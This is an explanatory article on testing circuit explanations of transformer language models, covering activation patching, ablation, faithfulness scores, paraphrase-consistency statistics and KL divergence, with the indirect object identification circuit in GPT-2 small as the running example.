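# Testing circuit explanations of language models with reworded prompts and KL divergence

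## What does a circuit claim say, and how is it tested by intervention?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal computations to work out how it produces its outputs. They often propose circuit explanations, which are claims that a small part of the network produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They support these claims mainly with experiments in which they change the activity of chosen parts while the network runs and measure what happens to the output. Two further checks build on these experiments. The first tests whether the circuit still accounts for the behaviour when the prompts are reworded without changing their meaning. The second tests whether the circuit reproduces all of the model's next-word probabilities or only the comparison that the researchers chose to score.

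### Transformers and circuits

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in between as a series of updates. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer adds the outputs of two kinds of component to that vector. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes weights over the tokens so far and brings across a weighted mix of what those positions hold. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After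 the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

Every component reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so one can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. A circuit claim specifies the subgraph and the behaviour, and often a role for each part. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term, because the subgraph a researcher finds depends on how they draw the graph, select the edges and measure success.

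The most studied example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". A simple three-step rule is enough to do this: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes, three of which match the steps of the rule.

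- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group of heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

The evidence for the heads' roles goes beyond their position in the graph. The name movers placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The other four classes make the circuit more complicated. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by a second route, negative name movers reduce the correct answer's logit,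 and backup name movers take over when the regular ones fail. The explanation doesn't cover the MLP layers, but the circuit relies on them, since removing all of them after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

### Patching

Any test needs a measure of the behaviour. For IOI, this is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Under softmax, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference of their logits. GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

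Activation patching then locates the parts that matter, by replacing a component's activation (the vector it outputs) in one run with its activation from a run on another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt that elicits the behaviour ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), and the researcher saves the activation of every component.
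2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a matched prompt with the deciding information changed. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

The score is the fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch recovers. With LD for the logit difference, always taken as "Mary" minus "John":

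recovered fraction = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises it from −3.5 to 0 recovers half the gap, so it scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means patching this single activation completely restored the behaviour. The researcher repeats this for every component and looks for high scores.

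The meaning of a high score depends on the corrupted prompt, because patching only finds components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds those that register the prompt's language and may miss those that recall the fact. Some studies corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the key tokens instead of swapping them. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods identified different heads in the IOI circuit. They recommend swaps, since noise seems to push the model into states it does not reach on ordinary text.

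### Ablation

Patching can also remove information instead of restoring it. Researchers call this ablation, and three versions are common.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later components may depend on the activation's usual average. Mean ablation substitutes that average, computed over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues used sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging over many such sentences preserves the information that a name belongs at this point, but not which name it is or whether any name occurs twice. Resample ablation substitutes the component's activation from a single other prompt, which is the same operation as patching from a corrupted run into a clean one. Its advantage is that the model produces the substituted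 value on some input, which may not be true of an average. For example, if a component's activations are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is the centre, where no activation falls.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit has to include the components that make the model predict a name rather than another kind of word. Mean ablation leaves those components' contribution in place, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

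### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if damaging it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only the circuit keeps its information. Miller and colleagues list four experiments, which differ in the prompt they use and in what they alter. The table gives the result expected from each if the circuit claim is right.

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result | Property tested |
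|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Behaviour fails | Necessity |
| Clean | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit from the clean run | Behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | Behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

Of the two sufficiency tests, replacing the activity on every connection outside the circuit is stricter, because information from the clean prompt can then travel only through the circuit. When a researcher instead restores the circuit's components inside a corrupted run, clean information can leak from them along connections that the circuit does not include.

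Most published circuit scores come from this stricter kind of test, and the name for the score is faithfulness: how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on a set of prompts. In its simplest form it is the circuit's mean logit difference divided by the full model's, which for the IOI circuit came to 87% under mean ablation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a version with a proper zero point:

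faithfulness = [LD(circuit) − LD(nothing)] / [LD(full model) − LD(nothing)]

Here "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model. A circuit can score above 1, for instance when it omits heads that work against the right answer.

Mechanistic Validity, an online project whose documentation (May 2026) collects named tests for circuit claims, proposes cut-offs for sufficiency and necessity. Its *Internal Validity* sets a minimum sufficiency ratio of 0.70 on prompts not used to find the circuit. For necessity, ablating the circuit must remove more than 10% of the behaviour, while ablating a random set of components of equal size must remove less than 5%. The necessity cut-off is low, since the project's own scale rates a drop of 10 to 30% as weak.

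A component can be necessary or sufficient for a behaviour without being both. In a well-known example from the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. From that experiment alone, the heads that normally write the answer would seem unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the pattern with logic gates. If either of two components is enough for the behaviour (an OR gate), damaging one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both (an AND gate), damaging one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. They therefore call patching clean activations into a corrupted run a sufficiency test, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run a necessity test. The labels vary across the field, and Mechanistic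 Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* describes the clean-into-corrupted score as "necessity-oriented". Heimersheim and Nanda's usage fits the experiment better, since a restored part can bring a behaviour back without being the only part that could.

### From parts to an algorithm

The weakest claim an intervention can support is that certain components matter. A component may matter only because a lot of information passes through it. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* makes this point about bottlenecks, which are necessary for every computation that runs through them but carry out none of them in particular. A stronger claim is that the components suffice, and a high faithfulness score supports it. But a set of heads could reproduce the right answers by a method other than the one in the researcher's diagram, so the claim that the components carry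 out a specific algorithm needs a different kind of evidence.

That evidence comes from interchange interventions. Some authors use the term for any activation patching. In the narrower sense, the researcher first writes down the supposed algorithm with its intermediate variables and specifies which component represents each variable. Then they patch that component from another prompt and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues give an example from addition. The school method carries a 1 from the units column when computing 17 + 25, but carries nothing when computing 30 + 47. If some component holds the carry, then patching it from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The model is much less likely to match this specific wrong answer by accident than to match a prediction that performance will drop.

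The evidence for the carrying hypothesis was weak. Meta's Llama-3.1 8B answered 96% of the benchmark's addition problems correctly, but intervening at the best candidate location for the carry produced the predicted output only 65% of the time. Mueller and colleagues count this as faint signs of success. The model may add without a carry variable, or it may encode one in a form that their methods cannot isolate.

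The evidence for the IOI circuit is stronger, at least for the middle stage. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that S-inhibition heads transmit both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, they took the heads' outputs from sentences with the first two names swapped ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") and patched them into the original. This kept the identity signal correct but made the position signal indicate "Mary". The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. With both signals reversed, it fell to −3.16, close to the negative of its normal value. A formula that adds the two effects fitted all the combinations with a mean error of 7% of the baseline, and position had more than twice the effect of identity. The evidence for the earlier heads is weaker,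 and Wang and colleagues list several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they left out for lack of time.

### What the interventions leave out

All of these results have been shown only for the prompts that produced them. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. The names came from a list of 100, and each template also had a version with the first two names in the other order. This gives a very large number of prompts with very little variety of wording. Six of the 15 templates begin with "Then", and every one introduces two people together before one of them gives or says something to the other. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the right name again ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The S-inhibition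 heads also attended to the extra "Mary", a pattern that the original prompts never produce and that the circuit analysis does not cover. The inserted sentence adds a distraction, so this is not a pure rewording, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a faithfulness score measured on a few templates also applies to other wordings with the same meaning.

The other gap is in the scoring, because a logit difference compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries in GPT-2. Heimersheim and Nanda count this as an advantage when the aim is to isolate the choice between two names, since anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. But it also allows a circuit to score perfectly while getting most of the output wrong. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average, and most of the remainder goes to words other than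 the two names. If a model assigns 49% to "Mary" and 1.4% to "John", and a circuit assigns them 3.5% and 0.1% and spreads the rest over unrelated words, the ratio is 35 to 1 in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and faithfulness is 100%. A measure over the whole distribution, such as KL divergence, would detect the failure.

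## How is a circuit tested for consistency across reworded prompts?

The most direct way to test whether a circuit depends on wording is to score the same circuit again on prompts that mean the same thing. Mechanistic Validity's *D08 — Prompt Paraphrase Robustness* defines such a test, called counterfactual consistency. It is one of the 58 tests in Mechanistic Validity's *Instruments*, which lists it among the measures of input-output behaviour. If a set of heads identifies the indirect object, it should do so for both "Then, Mary gave a drink to" and "After that, Mary handed a drink to". If the score drops on the second wording, the circuit may depend on some feature of the first template that is unrelated to the task.

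### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Take a circuit that someone has already found, and keep its heads and edges fixed.
2. Write K wordings of the same task instance. For IOI, an instance is a particular choice of names, object and place.
3. On each wording, ablate everything outside the circuit and compute a faithfulness score. Call the score on the *k*-th wording M*ₖ*.
4. Summarise the K scores with one or both of the formulas below.

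coefficient of variation (CV) = standard deviation of M₁, …, M*ₖ* / mean of M₁, …, M*ₖ*

consistency ratio = lowest score / highest score

The CV is the spread of the scores divided by their mean, so a CV of 0.10 means that the scores typically differ from the mean by about 10% of its value. The consistency ratio uses only the highest and lowest scores and equals 1 when all the scores are the same. Mechanistic Validity interprets the results as follows.

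| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| CV below 0.05 | Highly robust |
| CV from 0.05 to 0.15 | Mostly robust, with minor sensitivity to the template |
| CV from 0.15 to 0.3 | No label |
| CV above 0.3 | Dependent on the template |
| Consistency ratio above 0.9 | Worst wording close to the best |

Apart from the gap in the middle, the main weakness of these cut-offs is that nobody has calibrated them. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* treats a score as calibrated when one can place it on a known scale, and lists published faithfulness values for comparison, such as 87% for the IOI circuit. It lists none for the CV, and the project doesn't explain why it chose 0.05 or 0.3.

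Two hypothetical cases in *Measurement Theory* suggest that the table's CV cut-off for a template-specific result is too high and its cut-off for the top grade is too low. In the first, the IOI circuit scores 0.87 on its original template and 0.61 on a paraphrase. The documentation treats this as a template-specific result, but the CV of the two scores is only 0.18, far below the table's cut-off of 0.3 for that label. In the second, researchers redraw sets of 100 prompts from the same evaluation set, and the circuit's faithfulness varies around 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.06. That variation alone gives a CV of 0.07, so a circuit that is not sensitive to wording could still miss the top grade because of sampling noise.

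The definition also doesn't specify whether the standard deviation divides by K or by K − 1. With five wordings, dividing by K − 1 gives a value 12% larger, enough to move a result across a boundary. Nor does it settle whether to compare single prompts or templates. The formula treats each wording as a single prompt, while the project's script reports one score per template. This difference can matter a lot. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes circuits that match the model well on average but fluctuate widely from prompt to prompt. Averaging over many prompts per template removes much of that fluctuation, so the same circuit's scores will usually vary less between templates than between single prompts.

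### Why it is called "counterfactual consistency"

In this test, "counterfactual" refers to the ablation behind each score, which shows what the model would output if only the circuit had access to the real prompt. The researcher runs this ablation on every wording and checks whether the results agree. The term can be confusing because a counterfactual input in circuit research is usually the corrupted prompt that supplies replacement activations, and Mueller and colleagues use it this way in their benchmark. The reworded prompts in this test should instead preserve both the answer and the reason for it.

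"Consistency" has a different meaning in causal inference, where it is an assumption that connects observed data to hypothetical outcomes. For example, if a patient took a drug, the observed outcome is the one the patient would have had if assigned to take it. The closest equivalent in a neural network is that overwriting an activation with its existing value changes nothing, which a researcher can verify directly. A circuit could pass this check and still fail on every reworded prompt.

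Mechanistic Validity also has a separate criterion called consistency, which its *D — How to Choose an Instrument* measures by the spread of a score over eight versions of ablation or over random subsets of the prompts. A paper that calls a circuit "consistent" therefore has to specify what varied.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a circuit recovers 0.88, 0.85, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.41 of the full model's logit difference on five wordings. The mean is 0.78 and the standard deviation (dividing by five) is 0.186, which gives a CV of about 0.24. The consistency ratio is 0.41/0.90, or 0.46. The CV falls in the range that has no label, but the raw scores show that the circuit is steady on four wordings, with a CV of 0.02 among them, and loses more than half of the behaviour on the fifth.

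The documentation acknowledges that the test can't identify which feature of a template matters, so a single large failure like this has several possible causes. The fifth wording may have moved a name to a new place, but it may also contain a verb that the circuit handles badly, or have a poorly matched corrupted prompt. The full model might not do the task on that wording either. The same page is therefore too specific when it attributes such a failure to reliance on "a specific positional pattern".

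The CV also becomes less sensitive to a single failure as the number of wordings grows. With nineteen wordings at 0.87 and one at 0.41, the CV drops to 0.12 and the circuit counts as "mostly robust", although the consistency ratio is still 0.47. The project's script produces a table of the individual scores, which avoids this problem.

The second example uses KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's. Zero is a perfect match, and larger values are worse. Mechanistic Validity lists KL among the scores that can be used in the formulas. Suppose the five values are 0.002, 0.003, 0.002, 0.009 and 0.003. All of them are excellent, since even the largest is below 0.01 nats, the unit of KL divergence. But their mean is 0.0038 and their standard deviation is 0.0026, so the CV is about 0.69, more than twice the threshold for calling a circuit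 template-dependent. The consistency ratio is 0.22.

The same statistics can also make a poor circuit look highly robust. A circuit with KL values of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 is far from the model on every wording, but its CV is 0.03 and its ratio is 0.90. Both statistics divide by a quantity that approaches zero as the circuit improves, so tiny differences between good circuits' KL values look large. For KL, the mean and the worst value in nats are more informative. Another option is to divide each value by the KL divergence of the fully ablated model and subtract the result from 1, so that a perfect circuit scores 1. If full ablation gives 2 nats on every wording, the five good values become scores between 0.995 and 0.999, with a CV of about 0.001.

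A raw logit difference can also be a misleading score, because it varies with the full model's confidence. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on one wording and 2 on another, a circuit that reproduces both exactly has a CV of 0.33 and appears template-dependent. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's on the same wording removes this artefact.

Recovery fractions can exceed 1, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that they can also fall below 0, when a circuit does worse than the model with everything ablated. If a circuit scores 1.0 on one wording and 1.3 on another, the consistency ratio penalises it for the 1.0, even though 1.0 is a perfect score. If the mean is negative, the CV is also negative, and therefore technically below 0.05. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware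 Automatic Circuit Discovery*, also use a simpler score that avoids these problems: the circuit gets 1 if it picks the same next token as the full model and 0 otherwise. The average over many prompts always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores how close other tokens came to being picked.

Even with a suitable score, a low coefficient of variation (CV) doesn't mean that the circuit is good. A circuit that recovers about 0.30 of the behaviour on every wording easily passes the consistency test, but it falls far short of the project's minimum of 0.70 for sufficiency. The CV therefore has to be interpreted alongside the mean.

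### What counts as a rewording

Researchers can change the words, the sentence structure or the order of the names, and each change tests something different about the circuit.

The mildest change replaces content words and connectives, such as "gave" with "handed" or "then" with "afterwards". *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes such substitutions among its 15 rewordings of each IOI prompt. Some of the verbs are only loosely equivalent, since a person can offer a drink to someone who refuses it. The substitutions preserve the required next word, which is a looser standard than keeping the same meaning but probably the relevant one for a claim about how the model picks a name.

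Larger rewordings change the structure of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues move a clause to the front ("While A and B were …"), split the prompt into two sentences ("A and B visited the X. S then handed a Y to"), or emphasise the place ("It was at the X that S gave a Y to"). These rewordings change the distance between the names and the words around them, so they should expose a circuit that depends on a name's usual position in the template.

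The third change reverses the names in the opening clause, from "Mary and John went to the store" to "John and Mary went to the store". Researchers call the two versions ABBA and BABA, after the order in which the right answer (A) and the repeated name (B) appear in the full sentence. The reversal hardly affects the meaning, but it would expose a circuit that always outputs the first name, which would be right on every ABBA prompt and wrong on every BABA prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) samples 100 prompts for each combination of 15 sentence frames and two orders, 3,000 in total. With a balanced design like this, a researcher can tell whether a low score comes from the frame, the order or a particular pairing of the two.

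*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text and rewords their prompts at two levels. The first level changes only the instruction, so "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" becomes a request to rate the sentence's acceptability from 1 to 5. The second also renames the fields, for example from "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Statement A" and "Statement B".

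Researchers also test circuits on prompts that change more than the wording. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, the complexity or the domain. Turning an active sentence into a passive one is close to a paraphrase, but adding a third person to an IOI prompt or replacing names with single letters creates a different problem of the same type. If a circuit fails on one of these different problems, the claim about it may only need a narrower scope, whereas failure on a real paraphrase suggests that the circuit doesn't do what the claim says.

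Putting new names in the old template creates a new instance with the same wording, so it doesn't test paraphrase. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the original IOI study's evidence of robustness as partial, largely because the study did not systematically test other syntax, sentence lengths or natural text. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E5 — Robustness* recommends 15 new templates with different verbs and structures, and it lists reusing the templates from the circuit's discovery as the most common failure. A circuit search selects components that score well on its prompts, so a steady score across those prompts is weak evidence that the circuit will work on others.

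### Matching the corrupted prompts

Each new wording also needs its own corrupted prompt. Suppose a researcher scores the circuit on "After that, John handed a drink to", but takes the replacement activations from prompts in the old "When …" template. The ablation then changes both the names and the wording, so either change could cause a low score. Patching from an Italian sentence into an English one has the same problem, because the result mixes the effect of the language with the effect of the fact.

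For mean ablation, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses a separate set of averages for each template. If a researcher pooled templates of different lengths, the average activation at the tenth token might combine a name in one template with a verb in another, giving an activation unlike any the model would produce. The kind of corruption should also stay the same across templates, because it affects the zero point of the recovery fraction. Substituting three unrelated names leaves the model with no preference between the original two, while swapping the original names makes it prefer the wrong one.

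Zhang and colleagues turned these requirements into rules that a script can check for every pair of prompts:

- The final token is the same as in the original prompt, so the model makes its prediction after the same word.
- The key name or number appears as often as it did before. This matters for IOI, where the answer depends on which name occurs twice. The sentence "Mary had a good day", which Wang and colleagues inserted to confuse the model, would break this rule.
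- The clean and corrupted prompts differ only at the key words, and the text before and after is identical character for character.
- The template contains no word that gives away the answer, such as the name of a country in a prompt about someone's nationality.
- The template introduces no new person, such as a narrator or a journalist.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to draft the templates, inspected them by hand and discarded any that broke a rule. They then filled in the names and numbers with an ordinary script instead of asking a language model to paraphrase each prompt. A model that rewrites freely tends to substitute pronouns, drop modifiers or reorder phrases, and any of these changes can spoil the match between the clean and corrupted versions. With this much control, the IOI paraphrases are much more uniform than natural text, because each one still has to end in "to"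 and mention the same names the same number of times.

Rewording also disrupts some tasks more than others. Zhang and colleagues, who built their paraphrases to find circuits and not to score existing ones, compared the gradients that different prompts produce in GPT-2 small. A gradient describes how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its error. They divided the typical distance between the gradients for two rewordings of one prompt by the typical distance between the gradients for different prompts. The ratio was 0.13 for a simple choice between "is" and "are", 0.57 for IOI and 0.81 for a task about the colours of listed objects. This is another reason not to apply the same CV threshold to every task, since five rewordings may barely affect the computation in one task and change it considerably in another.

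### Keeping track of token positions

Many circuits specify where in the prompt each component acts. The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit, for instance, matter at the second occurrence of the repeated name. If a rewording adds three tokens to the beginning of the sentence, a circuit defined as "this head at token 10" refers to the wrong word, so it will score badly even if the model's method hasn't changed.

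One solution is to ignore position and include each component at every token. Haklay and colleagues describe two problems with this. An edge may raise the right answer's logit at one position and lower it at another, so the effects add up to almost zero and the edge appears unimportant. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On IOI in GPT-2 small, allowing effects to cancel changed 17% of the edges in the top 1%, while using the same method on different subsets of the data changed 4%.

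Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by manually identifying five token roles that all their templates share, including the correct name, the two occurrences of the repeated name and the final token. Haklay and colleagues generalised this with a "schema", which divides every prompt into labelled spans. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the spans include the indirect object ("Mary"), the first subject ("John"), the first action after the verb ("to the store,"), the second subject ("John") and the second action ("gave a drink"). A span can contain any number of tokens, so "Black Plague" can fill the same span as "war".

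They then find and test a circuit in four steps:

1. Estimate the importance of every edge in each prompt at its actual token positions.
2. Add up the scores of all token-level edges that connect the same pair of spans, and average the sums over the prompts.
3. Build the circuit from the most important edges between spans.
4. To test it on a prompt, translate each edge back into the tokens of that prompt and ablate everything else.

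In Haklay and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, these position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. Language models can also write the schemas, but the choice of spans affects faithfulness. For a task about years, a schema that Claude wrote from the text alone put all four digits of a year in one span. When they also told Claude which tokens most affected the model's output, its schema separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did. For small circuits, the schema written from the text alone gave lower faithfulness.

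Schemas work well for paraphrase tests when a rewording changes only the length of a phrase. They don't work when it changes the order, because every prompt has to contain the same spans in the same sequence. The sequence matters because information in these transformers flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an edge from "Mary" to "John" has no counterpart in a prompt where "John" comes first. Haklay and colleagues therefore use separate schemas for ABBA and BABA prompts. They could have merged the two names into one span, but that would mix signals that the IOI circuit has to keep apart. Moving a clause to the front of the sentence raises the same difficulty, so a researcher has to decide what "the same circuit" means in the new order before testing whether it still works.

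### Checking the full model first

A circuit can only explain a behaviour that the model shows, so testing a new wording starts with running the full model on it. Seemingly harmless changes to a prompt can have large effects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts with four sentence templates and eight objects. Accuracy on every template was within 4 percentage points of the overall 80%, but the model failed on 93% of the prompts in which the object was "the keys", compared with 7.5% for the other seven objects. When they repeated the experiment with other random samples, the failure rate for "the keys" was never below 75%.

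Their scoring may make this look worse than it would in a circuit study. They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, but "gave the keys to" could easily continue with "the". The model might still have given the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, and then the usual logit difference would not show the problem. A check of the full model should therefore include both its top prediction and the score the circuit test will use.

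Tokenization can also make a model fail on a prompt that looks normal. In the year task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave a valid answer every time and Llama-3-8B never did. Llama splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so its training data probably never contained the two-digit token "17" followed by another two-digit number.

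Scoring a circuit on such a prompt makes the recovery fraction unstable because its denominator is the difference between the full model and the fully ablated one. An error of 0.1 in the circuit's logit difference changes the score by 0.03 when the denominator is 3.5, but by 0.5 when it is 0.2. With a small denominator, the CV can increase sharply for reasons that have little to do with the circuit.

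Evaluators usually keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. In a paraphrase test, it makes sense to keep an instance only if the model answers all of its wordings correctly, so that every score covers the same names and objects. The model's accuracy on each wording should appear next to the CV, because if the filter removes most of one wording's prompts, those left may be unusual. Filtering also hides whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, as a full explanation should. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* includes both kinds of prompt in its final evaluation, with 25,775 IOI prompts that the model got right and 225 that it got wrong.

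### Three things that can stay the same

A low coefficient of variation (CV) shows that one fixed circuit scores about the same across wordings. Researchers also use "robust to paraphrase" for two other results, and any of the three can hold without the others.

The fixed-circuit score is the easiest to measure, but it can stay steady because the circuit contains several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this with two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, and nearly all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. Similarly, a circuit found on a mixture of wordings might pass the consistency test because it includes one set of components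 for each sentence frame.

The second possibility is that a new search on the reworded prompts returns the same circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* traces the circuit again at each level of rewording, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tests a widely used search method under several disturbances, including paraphrases. Such tests measure how much two circuits overlap, often with the Jaccard index (the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either). The overlap can be low even when both circuits have high and steady scores. If the model has spare components that can do the same job, such as the backup name movers in IOI, two searches may return different ones.

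The third form of consistency is that the model computes the same internal variable on every wording, such as which name occurs twice. Mueller and colleagues separate circuit search from variable search in their benchmark, and the variable needs its own test, which is an interchange intervention between prompts with different wordings. *Criterion E5 — Robustness* includes a version of this test in which a variable's location found on one template must give accurate predictions on templates that the search did not use.

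This last result is the most relevant to a claim about which algorithm the model uses. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry both the identity and the position of the repeated name, so the model could rely mainly on position in one sentence frame and mainly on identity in another. The same heads would be active in both, so a new search would find them again, and the faithfulness score might not change even though the model solved the two prompts differently.

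## How does KL divergence measure whether an explanation is complete?

A circuit can have the same faithfulness score on every wording and still get most of the model's output wrong, because the usual score, the logit difference, compares only two tokens. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. Researchers use it to score a circuit with everything else ablated, and to score causal scrubbing, a stricter test of whether each part of the circuit computes what they hypothesize. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* calls a circuit "explanatorily complete" if it passes causal scrubbing with a low KL, on the grounds that the hypothesis then accounts for every activation that matters.

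### The formula

Let P be the full model's next-token distribution on a prompt, and Q the circuit's. Mechanistic Validity's *D03 — KL Divergence* uses the standard definition:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens *v* of P(*v*) × log [P(*v*) / Q(*v*)]

For each token, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by the full model's probability. The circuit's score is the mean KL divergence over all the prompts. Researchers usually measure it only where the model has to produce the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, use the last token of the prompt. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses the same formula under the name "distribution-level faithfulness".

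With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The KL divergence is the average number of extra nats needed to encode the full model's tokens with a code designed for the circuit's distribution. For tokens sampled from the full model, *e* raised to the power −KL is the typical ratio (the geometric mean) of the circuit's probability to the model's. The circuit typically gives such a token 90% of the model's probability at 0.1 nats and 37% at 1 nat.

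Suppose the model and a circuit produce these probabilities after "John gave a drink to":

| | Mary | John | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (P) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Circuit (Q) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| P × ln(P/Q) | 0.485 | 0.069 | −0.220 |

"Mary" is seven times as probable as "John" in both rows, so both have a logit difference of ln 7, or 1.95, and the circuit's faithfulness is 100%. But the terms in the bottom row add up to a KL divergence of 0.33 nats. A single term can be negative, as the last one is here, but the total can't be. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Because all other tokens are treated as one category, 0.33 is a minimum. The KL divergence over the full vocabulary is higher if the circuit also gets the proportions among those tokens wrong.

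These properties also make KL useful for finding circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, a search algorithm that starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, deleting each edge whose removal raises the KL by less than a chosen threshold. An early version used the logit difference on the IOI task instead. During a single run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the full model's was 3.55. Under a search that maximises the logit difference, 5.0 counts as an improvement, but KL penalises deviation from the model in either direction.

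The negative name mover heads lower the correct name's logit. They help produce the model's output, but a search for a high logit difference discards them. When Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds. Omitting them therefore increases KL divergence, but the increase may be small enough for a circuit without them to pass.

### Which errors KL penalises

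KL is asymmetric, so swapping the model and the circuit changes the result. In the example above, KL(P‖Q) is 0.33 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.38. The usual order weights each token by the full model's probability, so the score rises most when the circuit gives a low probability to a token the full model is likely to output.

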